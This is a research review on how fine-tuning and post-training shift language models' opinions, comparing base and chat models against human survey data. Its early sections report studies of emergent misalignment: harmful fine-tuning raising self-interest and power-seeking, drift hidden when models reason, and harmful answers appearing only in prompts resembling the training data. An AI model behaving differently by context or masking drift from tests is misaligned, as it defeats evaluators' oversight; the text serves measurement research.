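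Testing only the overall average would avoid the problem but could miss real drift. In a preliminary run across seven dimensions of safety, Kaplan found no significant change in the overall score after harmful fine-tuning, although self-interest had worsened by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions on self-interest and measured a 12-point drop. Some shrinkage is normal on a retest when researchers pick a topic because its first result was large. A topic that stands out in an opinion survey also needs to be retested with new questions before anyone relies on the size of the shift.

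### Reasoning can hide a shift

Kaplan's most important warning is about models that reason before answering. The table shows how many percentage points the aligned share on self-interest changed compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
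| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen's internal reading, as % of its full shift | 20 | 49 | 71 | 94 | 100 |

With reasoning on, Kaplan could not detect drift until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed steady drift. So did an internal reading, which measures how far the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) have moved in a direction associated with seeking power. This reading is sensitive to drift but not specific to it. Training on correct advice alone moved it about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model's behavior less aligned.

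In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, reasoning for at most 256 tokens hid most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed the answers the model gives without reasoning, or that reasoning restores the effect of its original safety training. Reasoning also pushed every version toward the top of the scale, where there is less room for differences, but this can't account for a 30-point gap.

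Kaplan did not test opinions, and safety training may give a model more guidance for reasoning about shutdown than about taxes. But reasoning does affect opinions. Madur found that turning reasoning on changed 1% to 9% of a model's verdicts on 100 moral scenarios, and Debevc and colleagues found that writing out reasoning before choosing an answer shifted models' measured political positions.

Researchers should therefore test both chat models with reasoning on and off, and compare them only under the same setting. Results without reasoning compare better with those of a base model that answers directly, while results with reasoning show what users of a reasoning model would see. Researchers should also count unfinished answers. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which may have hidden some drift, because the longest reasoning seemed to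 show more of it.

### Shifts that appear only in some contexts

A model can also pass a standard test because the questions don't resemble its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. The models rarely gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, but did so much more often when the prompt resembled the harmful training examples. For GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code, the rate of harmful answers was below 0.4% on ordinary questions and 25% when the prompt asked for answers formatted like code. Further training on harmless conversations reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

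Fine-tuning could shift a chat model's opinions only in contexts that resemble the training data. A model fine-tuned on legal documents, for example, might give its old answers in a survey but new ones when the same question comes up in a draft contract. To check, researchers can ask some of the questions in the format and subject matter of the fine-tuning data. The original chat model has to answer them in that context too, because a legal setting may change its opinions even without fine-tuning. Only the difference between the two models in the same context is drift. Researchers should report it separately for each context, since averaging over mostly ordinary questions could hide it.

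## How far ordinary post-training moves opinions from the base model and from people

A chat model's opinions can drift back only as far as post-training moved them, so researchers need to know how far that was. Most studies measure how far the chat model's and base model's opinions each are from people's, and few compare the two models directly. In the best current comparison, post-training widened the gap between a model's simulated answers and the American public's by 5 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

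### The early evidence

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs against the Pew surveys. The table gives some of the models' scores for alignment with US citizens, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Base model | Score | Post-trained model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (OpenAI, 350 million weights) | 0.823 | text-ada-001 | 0.707 |
| davinci (OpenAI, 175 billion) | 0.790 | text-davinci-001 | 0.714 |
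| | | text-davinci-003 | 0.700 |
| j1-grande (AI21 Labs, 17 billion) | 0.812 | j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.802 |

All the post-trained models matched people less well than the base models did, although AI21's barely changed. The distance from people, which is 1 minus the score, was 0.21 for davinci and 0.30 for text-davinci-003. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a different base model that the study did not include, so these two are not a true before-and-after pair. Even the least typical of the 60 demographic groups matched the public better than any of the nine models did.

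The OpenAI models also changed in which political groups they resembled. Davinci matched liberals (0.774) and very conservative people (0.772) about equally well. Text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, scoring 0.05 lower for liberals and 0.11 lower for the very conservative. Its answers came closest to the most common answers among liberals and moderates, but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups.

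The base models' scores overstate how well they know the public's opinions. The highest score belongs to ada, the smallest model in the study, which is unlikely to know those opinions best. Ada may have scored well because its answers were close to an even split, as other base models' were in the census test described earlier. An even split would score about 0.82 on 59 economics questions from one of the same Pew polls, which is as good as ada's score on the full set and better than davinci's. Only 1.5% of people chose the option of refusing to answer, but ada gave it 17% of its probability, close to the 20% it would get from a random choice among five options.

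Sorensen and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with more pairs and also checked the spread of the answers. They used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and read the probabilities of the answer letters. Each prompt began with a few sample questions, with randomly chosen answers to avoid suggesting an opinion. The table shows their results for Americans, whose own answers had an average entropy of 0.99. "Shuffled" is the distance after shuffling the answer labels.

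| Base model → post-trained model | Entropy | Jensen–Shannon distance to Americans | Distance when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 1.38 → 1.15 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 1.38 → 0.67 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B → chat version | 1.20 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B → chat version | 1.19 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B → chat version | 1.40 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 |
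| davinci-002 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.24 → 0.76 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.59 |

Post-training increased the distance in every row, but by very different amounts. Alpaca and Tulu both started from LLaMA, and Tulu moved more than four times as far from Americans as Alpaca did. The OpenAI row is uncertain because nobody outside the company can confirm that davinci-002 is the base of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a personality questionnaire, that pair was the only one whose post-trained model came closer to people.

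All the base models' answers were more evenly spread than people's, and all the chat models' answers except Alpaca's were less evenly spread than people's. Even the closest base model's answers were further from Americans' answers (a distance of 0.36) than Japanese people's answers were (0.26).

The shuffled distances suggest that the base models' advantage comes mostly from spreading probability over more answers. This goes further than Sorensen and colleagues, who conclude only that entropy explains some of the similarity to people. Assigning the probabilities to their original answers instead of random ones brought both versions of Gemma 0.09 closer to Americans, and both versions of Llama 2 13B 0.14 closer. So the chat models seem to have identified popular answers about as well as their base models, but were further from people because they put too much probability on too few answers.

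More recent results from Liu, Kaneko and Chu support the same conclusion. They asked three chat models to answer as people from 66 countries and regions. The models' most likely answer letter and the top answer in their stated distributions were about equally close to people's most common answer. But the full set of letter probabilities matched people less well than the stated distributions did, with alignment scores of 0.77 to 0.80 compared with 0.84 to 0.88.

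Outside opinion surveys, narrowing explains only part of the effect of post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of hundreds of behavioral experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how well models predicted each person's next choice. Post-training made the predictions worse in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The models' top prediction was right less often, which would not happen if post-training had only made them more certain. The largest losses were in reasoning and language tasks. Post-training teaches models to reason correctly, which makes them worse at predicting people's mistakes. This explanation does not apply to opinion questions, such as those about the death penalty, because they have no correct answer to teach.

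The average effect was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions. It grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models improved. If opinions follow the same trend, figures from 2023 and 2024 may understate the gap in current models.

### Three current pairs

The most useful current evidence comes from Grief-Albert and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Olmo 3, each alongside its base model. They distinguish two tasks. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual, and the researchers add up the answers. In estimation, the model states what share of people would choose each option.

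For emulation, the base models continued an interview transcript that stopped where the participant would reply. The chat models were told to simulate a survey participant. Neither kind of model saw the answer options. Each model wrote 100 replies to each of the 59 economics questions, and another language model matched every reply to one of the four options in the Pew survey. The researchers did this seven times: once without specifying a group, and once each for Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

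The table shows the average distance from people's real answers across these seven conditions. "TV" is total variation distance, and "W" is Wasserstein distance in steps along the four-point scale.

| | Emulation, TV | Emulation, W | Estimation, TV | Estimation, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-14B, chat | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
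| Olmo 3 7B, chat | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, chat | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Even split | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

All three chat models did worse at emulation than their base models and, by total variation, worse than an even split. Two replies from the same chat model also had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in their word pairs as two replies from its base model, even though the researchers sampled the chat models at a temperature of 1.5.

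The order mostly reversed when the models estimated the public's answers. Post-training improved the estimates from Qwen and the larger Olmo model, and made almost no difference to those from the smaller Olmo model. This fits the earlier finding that chat models can describe distributions they cannot sample from.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a chat model answers a survey as an assistant playing a Democrat or a Protestant, and that its answers vary less because they all come from this same assistant character. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training lowers entropy without any such character, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

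These figures also limit how far apart the chat and base models can be. Total variation is a true distance, so the gap between two models is at least the difference between their gaps to the public and at most the sum. With no group specified, Qwen's base model was 24 points from the public and its chat model was 45, so the two were between 21 and 68 points apart. The limits are 18 and 68 for the larger Olmo pair, and 5 and 53 for the smaller one. These ranges are too wide to be much use for calculating a reversion share, so a researcher has to compare the chat and base models directly. Some of the difference may also come from the prompts, which were not the same for the base and chat models.

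### Differences between groups

A model could match the public as a whole and still misrepresent how groups differ. Grief-Albert and colleagues therefore measured the distance between each pair of the six groups (15 pairs), first in people's answers and then in each model's.

| | Size of group differences (people = 1) | Correlation with real differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.69 | 0.75 |
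| Qwen3-14B, chat | 2.24 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chat | 2.01 | 0.35 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, chat | 2.06 | 0.59 |

If two groups of people differ by 20 points, a base model's answers for those groups would typically differ by about 14 points and a chat model's by more than 40. Answers that vary too little within each group can alone produce this exaggeration. For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, a model that always gives each group's majority answer turns a 20-point difference into a 100-point one.

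The correlations show whether the groups that differ most in reality also differ most in the model. The base models had higher correlations than their post-trained versions in the two smaller model pairs, but the correlations were almost equal in the largest. Each correlation is based on only 15 pairs of groups, all drawn from the same six groups, so even the larger gaps in correlation are uncertain.

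### How human-like the base models are

These results support the claim that base models are more human-like than chat models when both answer as individuals, but they do not show that base models are close to people. On the SimBench scale, where 0 means matching people only as well as an even split across the answers and 100 means a perfect match, the three base models' average total variation distances convert to scores of about 3, 8 and −1. Their advantage over an even split is clearer on Wasserstein distance, which was 21% to 29% lower for the base models.

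Base models beat an even split on total variation in 11 of 21 comparisons, but the result depended on which people they were compared with. All three models beat it for Democrats and very liberal people, and none did for Republicans or very conservative people. This is partly because people in the liberal groups agreed with one another more, which makes an even split a poor guess for them. But the base models' answers were also closer to Democrats' (24 to 26 points away) than to Republicans' (28 to 30).

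If later training returned Qwen's chat model completely to its base model, its total variation distance from the public would fall from 45 points to 24. If the training instead made it answer at random, the distance would fall to 25. By this measure, a model that recovered its base model's opinions would be barely closer to the public than one that answered at random. Wasserstein distance separates the two outcomes better, since it would fall from 0.65 to 0.40 after a full return and to 0.55 with random answers.

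The study's 59 questions all concern economics, where opinion follows party lines, so the base models may do worse at reproducing group differences on less partisan subjects. The survey's age is less likely to explain the gap between base and chat models, because the study compares both with the same 2019 answers.

The judge is a bigger concern. On 200 replies, it agreed with a member of the research team 74% of the time, a kappa of 0.66 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It also marked an average of 13% to 21% of the base models' replies as unusable. Judge errors can affect the two versions differently. When a model's 100 replies vary, some mistakes cancel out, but when they are nearly identical, the judge may make the same mistake 100 times.

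The researchers also ran a check without a judge, reading the probabilities that Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights gave to each answer letter. At every model size, the base model's answers were closer to people's than the chat model's were, so the judge does not explain the direction of the result. The size of the difference remains uncertain, however, because at 14 billion weights the base model's answers were no closer to people's than nearly even probabilities would be.

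### Consensus and disagreement

The gap also depends on how divided people are. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on SimBench and grouped the questions by the entropy of people's answers, where 1 is an even split. Where people mostly agreed, the post-trained models scored up to 40 points higher. Their advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8 the base models did better.

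The exact crossover point is uncertain because the researchers elicited answers from base and chat models in different ways. The pattern still makes sense, since a narrow distribution matches people's answers well when nearly everyone agrees and poorly when they are split.

Questions that divide people are common. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that in 57% of the question-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, no answer had more than 60% support. A test that mostly uses questions people agree on could therefore miss the narrowing, or even make post-training look like an improvement.

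### One answer that contains several views

All these comparisons count a chat model's consistency as a loss of variety. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, offer another interpretation: a chat model may put into one answer the views that its base model spreads over many. ("Overton" refers to the range of views that people consider reasonable.)

In one test, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models answered 434 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the wage gap is a myth. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4 labeled each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. The chat model's answers varied less from one to the next, but each contained more content, averaging 412 words compared with 37 for the base model's.

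Lake and colleagues also looked for useful content that the chat model had lost. On 50 open-ended requests for information or advice, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. Base-model answers with a lot of new content tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly contained what the chat model also said. They conclude that post-training had mainly filtered and combined the base model's answers.

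In a further experiment, the base model received sample exchanges and a summary of the chat model's answer. The closest of its five attempts shared nearly as many words with the chat model's answer as two of the chat model's own answers shared with each other. The summary made this an easy test, but the result suggests that the base model could already produce answers like the chat model's.

This is consistent with the survey results because the tasks differ. A chat model can't present both sides when it has to pick a multiple-choice answer or speak as one Republican. Lake and colleagues say they did not study the loss of variety on subjective questions related to identity, which earlier survey research had examined. Presenting both sides is also not always an improvement, as with their question about dinosaurs on Noah's ark.

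A greater weakness is that they compared the chat model's answers with the base model's and not with the views that people hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring coverage, the share of people's views that the model's answer includes, and validity, the share of the views in the answer that people hold. If four views are common among the public and an answer presents three views, two of which are among those four, its coverage is 50% and its validity is 67%. A chat model could include everything useful that its base model wrote and still have low coverage if the base model missed the same views.

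Later work gives the filtering explanation only limited support. According to Grief-Albert and colleagues, a 2026 benchmark by Poole-Dayan and others found that post-trained models underrepresent the range of human views on open subjective questions. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, report that alignment reduces the diversity of models' concepts. Under either finding, a single answer from a chat model could still contain more views than one from its base model. Developers can also train a model directly to include more views in each answer, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a small model.

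If Lake and colleagues are right about ordinary conversations, a chat model whose opinions move back toward the base model's could show each user fewer views. Suppose a chat model presents both sides in every answer, and later training makes it argue for one side in half of its answers and for the other side in the rest. Its stance distribution would be more varied and closer to the base model's, but each reader would see only one side. To detect this, researchers should report how many views each answer contains as well as how much the answers differ.

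## Finding which training stage moved the opinions

The gap between a base model's opinions and its chat model's builds up over several stages of training. If further fine-tuning later closes part of that gap, ablations that change or remove one part of the training at a time can show which stage's effect has weakened. The ablations so far suggest that SFT usually moves opinions most, probably because SFT data contain opinions, while the two responses in an ordinary preference pair mostly differ in style.

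### Separating the stage, the data and the method

Comparing Olmo 3's released checkpoints shows at which stage the answers changed but not why, since both the data and the method change from one stage to the next. To separate the two effects, the researcher trains several copies of one checkpoint on the same data with different methods, then several copies with the same method on different data. The researcher should save extra checkpoints during each run, especially near the beginning, when opinions can shift quickly.

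Each stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced. If SFT has already made 95% of a model's answers neutral, DPO can't make them much more neutral and will appear to have little effect, even if DPO without SFT would have made the answers just as neutral.

Liu and colleagues therefore compared five training paths. One used SFT alone, and the others followed SFT with DPO, with GRPO, or with both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and favors those that score above their average. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture of two groups' opinions, so the last stage usually started from a model that didn't lean strongly toward either group.

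On questions that the training covered, all five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the last stage's data. If 70% of the training answers came from one group, more than 70% of the model's answers matched that group's. The exaggeration was weaker when GRPO came last than when DPO did, even in models trained with all three methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers nearly all agree, which leaves GRPO few differences in reward to learn from.

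The result also depended on the starting point. DPO on a balanced mixture left most of a strong partisan lean in place, unlike the second round of SFT described earlier.

### How SFT data set a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues ran the most detailed ablation of opinions, following models through SFT and preference optimization. They started with PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. They turned the prompts into questions, dropped the factual ones, and kept 50 on each of 11 contested topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Its labels matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample of 100 answers.

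They define two measures for each stance on each topic. Drift magnitude is the change in the stance's average probability:

*M* = *v*(end of stage) − *v*(start of stage).

Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before *v* enters the 95% confidence interval around its highest or lowest value. If support for immigration rises from 30% to 50%, its drift magnitude is 0.20. If it enters the interval around its peak after 300 of 3,000 steps, its drift time is 0.10.

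Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, on two popular SFT datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and responses that text-davinci-003 generated. Of the examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

The models' opinions shifted to reflect their training data. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 38 points, while training it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference. WildChat is more than five times as large as Alpaca, but its drift time was 0.09, meaning the shift was nearly complete after about 540 of roughly 6,000 steps. That is half as many steps as the whole Alpaca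 run.

Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. Bhatia and colleagues found that, of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced answer. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already post-trained. In an ablation, the tendency to refuse looks like an effect of SFT, although it came from another model's post-training.

"Support" also has no fixed political direction, since a model can support both immigration and the death penalty. Alpaca's 67% therefore indicates a tendency to agree more than an ideology.

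Bhatia and colleagues did not study how pretraining shapes values. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's stances have a consistent direction. The two sets of results are compatible if SFT mainly changes how often and how strongly a model takes a side, while pretraining has more influence on which side it takes.

### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They conclude that this caused "minimal to no value drift". The table shows their results for UltraFeedback, in percentage points.

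| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| | Neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| | Oppose | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| | Neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| | Oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| Climate change | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| | Neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |
| | Oppose | −1 | +10 | −3 |

"Minimal" poorly describes a 20- or 27-point rise in support for climate action, when the SFT shift on immigration was 38 points. Rises of that size are also unlikely to be noise, because a test of 50 questions with five answers each can reliably detect a change of about 13 points under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size example. The 5-point changes could easily be chance.

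The neutral share fell in all nine cases. The table does not name the model, but the surrounding text suggests that it is the small Llama model trained on WildChat. If so, preference optimization removed 10 to 17 of the 38 points that SFT had added to the neutral share on immigration, so on that one measure the model had moved partway back toward its base model before its ordinary post-training was finished.

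Even so, these changes are mostly smaller than those from SFT, which Bhatia and colleagues convincingly attribute to the response pairs used in training. In most pairs from both datasets, the better and worse responses take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so training on them provides little signal for changing the model's stance.

### Preference data with opposed stances

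To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the responses did disagree. For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it. The supportive response counted as better in one set of runs, and the opposing response in the other.

They conclude that PPO largely preserves the stances from SFT and that SimPO changes them modestly. They also conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already favors but moves the model only partway toward a stance it doesn't favor. The table shows their results as the percentage-point change in the stance that the preference data favored, averaged over the 11 topics.

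| Starting model | Favored stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, trained on WildChat | Support | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| | Oppose | 5 | 49 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, trained on WildChat | Support | −2 | 44 | 15 |
| | Oppose | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Model trained on Alpaca | Support | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| | Oppose | 36 | 27 | 2 |

The conclusion about PPO holds only for the models trained on WildChat. In the models trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by 36 points on average, more than DPO did. One possible explanation is that PPO learns only from answers the model produces. The WildChat models were mostly neutral, so they may rarely have produced an opposing answer for PPO to reward.

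However, the Alpaca results need checking. The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models on all 11 topics. This is almost certainly a mistake, so it's unclear which model the last two rows describe.

The claim about DPO fits Qwen but not Llama, which moved slightly further toward opposition than toward support. On abortion, the Llama model's opposing share rose by 90 points, so it must have started at 10% or less and ended at 90% or more.

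The comparison between methods is also complicated by differences in learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. All three methods used the same preference data, but DPO's learning rate was 10⁻⁵, 20 times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ used for the other two. Bhatia and colleagues followed published recommendations for each method, so the results are a fair guide to what typical recipes do. They attribute SimPO's small effect to its objective, but they varied only the margin by which the better response must lead, so the low learning rate could be part of the reason.

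### What β does in DPO

Bhatia and colleagues also say that in DPO, a smaller β (the penalty strength introduced earlier) keeps the model closer to the reference copy. This conflicts with the standard account and is the reverse of PPO, where a larger β keeps the model closer.

In the standard account, β works the same way in both methods. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which trained a model to speak for political parties, describes DPO's β as the strength of an implicit penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The formulas in Bhatia and colleagues' own paper support this. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as an answer's reward, up to a constant, where π and π_ref are the answer's probabilities under the new model and the reference copy. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*, the best-fitting model multiplies the reference copy's odds of A over B by

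(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β).

A smaller β allows more movement. With *p* = 0.6, the odds rise about 58-fold when β is 0.1 but only 2.25-fold when β is 0.5.

Bhatia and colleagues report that their experiments confirmed the opposite pattern. This could happen in a short run, because the slope of the DPO loss at the start of training is proportional to β, so a larger β can speed up early learning. Such an effect of training speed would not show that a small β keeps the model close to its reference model. Anyone choosing β to limit a shift in opinions should follow the standard account and then measure how far the model moved.

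### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Other researchers have studied at which training stage a model's answers become similar to one another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. These were the base model and checkpoints from the three lines described earlier: Think (which reasons before answering), Instruct (which answers directly) and RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only).

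Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including math, summaries and contested topics. The researchers converted the answers to embeddings and averaged the distance between every pair, a measure they call semantic diversity. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
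| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Karouzos and colleagues link the different patterns to the data. Think's SFT examples came from only two models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. But Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. The Think model had already lost 62% of its diversity, and the second round of SFT brought the loss down to 38%. The experiment shows that SFT on broader data can restore some lost diversity, but not how much Instruct would have lost if it had started from the base model.

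DPO's effect also depended on the training before it. Think had only 38% of its diversity left when DPO began and lost about a tenth of that, while Instruct had 62% left and lost more than a third of it. The two lines also used different preference data, so the starting point alone can't explain why DPO affected them differently.

RL-Zero kept the variety, at 93%, partly because reinforcement learning alone did little to turn the base model into an assistant. On PRISM prompts, a judge model preferred the finished Think model's answers to the base model's 94% of the time, but preferred the RL-Zero models' answers to the base model's only 52% to 63% of the time.

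*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) found that the earlier Olmo 2 model's responses became less diverse at every stage, after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Its diversity score is based on how well a separate base model could predict one response after reading the others, with an adjustment that stops nonsense from counting as variety.

### Why varied answers can share one stance

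The Think line lost 78% of its semantic diversity on PRISM, the contested-topics set. The other measures on the same prompts show that this doesn't mean it lost 78% of its range of opinion.

| PRISM answers | Semantic diversity | Variety of wording | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.408 | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.100 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| Think, finished | 0.091 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
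| Instruct, after SFT | 0.141 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Instruct, finished | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Variety of wording, measured by distinct words and phrases, roughly tripled while semantic diversity collapsed. Think's contradiction score, which comes from a classifier that compares pairs of answers, stayed above 1, meaning that contradictions still outweighed agreement. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether these contradictions were different positions or just incoherence.

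Semantic diversity can overstate or understate how much a model's opinions vary. If a model gives 16 answers in favor of immigration, some about labor shortages and others about refugees or family reunions, the embeddings may be far apart even though the stance never changes. Eight short essays for the death penalty and eight against may have similar embeddings if they all share the same structure and the same facts about deterrence and wrongful convictions. A base model can also score highly because its answers wander off the subject, and losing that kind of variety doesn't remove any opinions.

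A stance distribution for a whole topic can hide differences between questions. If a model always supports immigration on one question and always opposes it on another, its average is 50% support and 50% opposition. Bhatia and colleagues average over 50 questions per topic, so their topic-level results can't show whether a model does this. Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating distances separately for each question, as the earlier measures of reversion do.

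No study has yet combined the two approaches by labeling the stance of repeated answers to the same question at every Olmo 3 stage and reporting how much the stances vary. The checkpoints are public, so this would require no new training.

### SFT in a frontier model

These experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a related test on much more capable models in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). The team applied only Gemini's SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared these models with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

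The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly. The tests covered decisions in ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The team also used automated raters to look for various behaviors in responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. It had not expected the two models to be so similar, and it now plans to focus more of its safety work on SFT.

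The post is short and informal, and the team warns against applying the finding to other model families or assuming that it will hold for future versions of Gemini. The team also says that many of the behaviors the automated raters flagged were probably false positives. The comparison shows that pretraining and SFT together were enough to produce similar scores, but not how much each contributed. The post describes no test of political or moral opinions, so it supports Bhatia and colleagues' broad conclusion about SFT but doesn't confirm it for opinions.

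### What an ablation must hold constant

A researcher comparing two datasets should start every run from the same checkpoint and match the number of examples, their length, the training steps and the learning rate. Where possible, the prompts should also match, so that only the responses differ. For example, two teacher models could answer the same 50,000 prompts, which would separate the teacher's influence from that of the prompts' subjects.

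Methods are harder to match because DPO and PPO have different objectives, so the same learning rate may not have the same effect in both. It is safer to run each method at several learning rates and values of β, then compare runs that have moved equally far from the starting checkpoint, measured by KL divergence on ordinary prompts unrelated to the opinion test. If DPO still changes opinions more at the same distance, the method is a more convincing explanation for the difference.

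The measurement also has to stay the same across training stages. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to prompts for base models only, so their SFT results may include a small effect of the prompt. Karouzos and colleagues used the same sampling settings for every checkpoint. These settings lowered the base model's diversity by 11% compared with its recommended settings, far too little to explain the 62% loss in Think.

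Finally, each run needs repeating with different random seeds. Liu and colleagues repeated all five of their paths with two more seeds and still found that training exaggerated the imbalance in the data. An experiment could combine two SFT datasets, two preference datasets and two preference methods, using three seeds throughout, for a total of six SFT runs and 24 preference runs. This is practical with small models, and it would show whether a preference method has the same effect after different kinds of SFT, which the conflicting PPO results leave unclear.

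## Whether further fine-tuning returns a model to its pretraining distribution

Further fine-tuning can undo part of a chat model's safety training, and on some measures the fine-tuned model resembles the base model. But nearly all of this evidence concerns harmful or negative text, and much of it has other explanations. For opinions, researchers have mainly shown that post-training leaves a pretraining distribution to which the model could return.

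### What is left to return to

Later training on unrelated data could not bring back a base model's opinions if post-training had erased them, but a small change might be enough if post-training had only kept them out of the answers. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) looked for traces of partisanship inside Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training.

The study uses a classifier from earlier work, which was trained to distinguish Republicans from Democrats using the chat model's activations on 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress. The classifier's weights at layer 18 of 32 define a direction ω. A text's partisan score is *h* · ω, where *h* is the vector of activations at that layer. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086.

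Tam gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday subjects such as cooking a steak.

| Partisan score over 84 prompts | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |

The standard deviation fell by about 70%. The base model's text described abortion access as a right and Medicare for All as a disaster, while the chat model's text described each issue neutrally or listed arguments on both sides. Tam concludes that post-training compressed the partisan signal without removing the direction.

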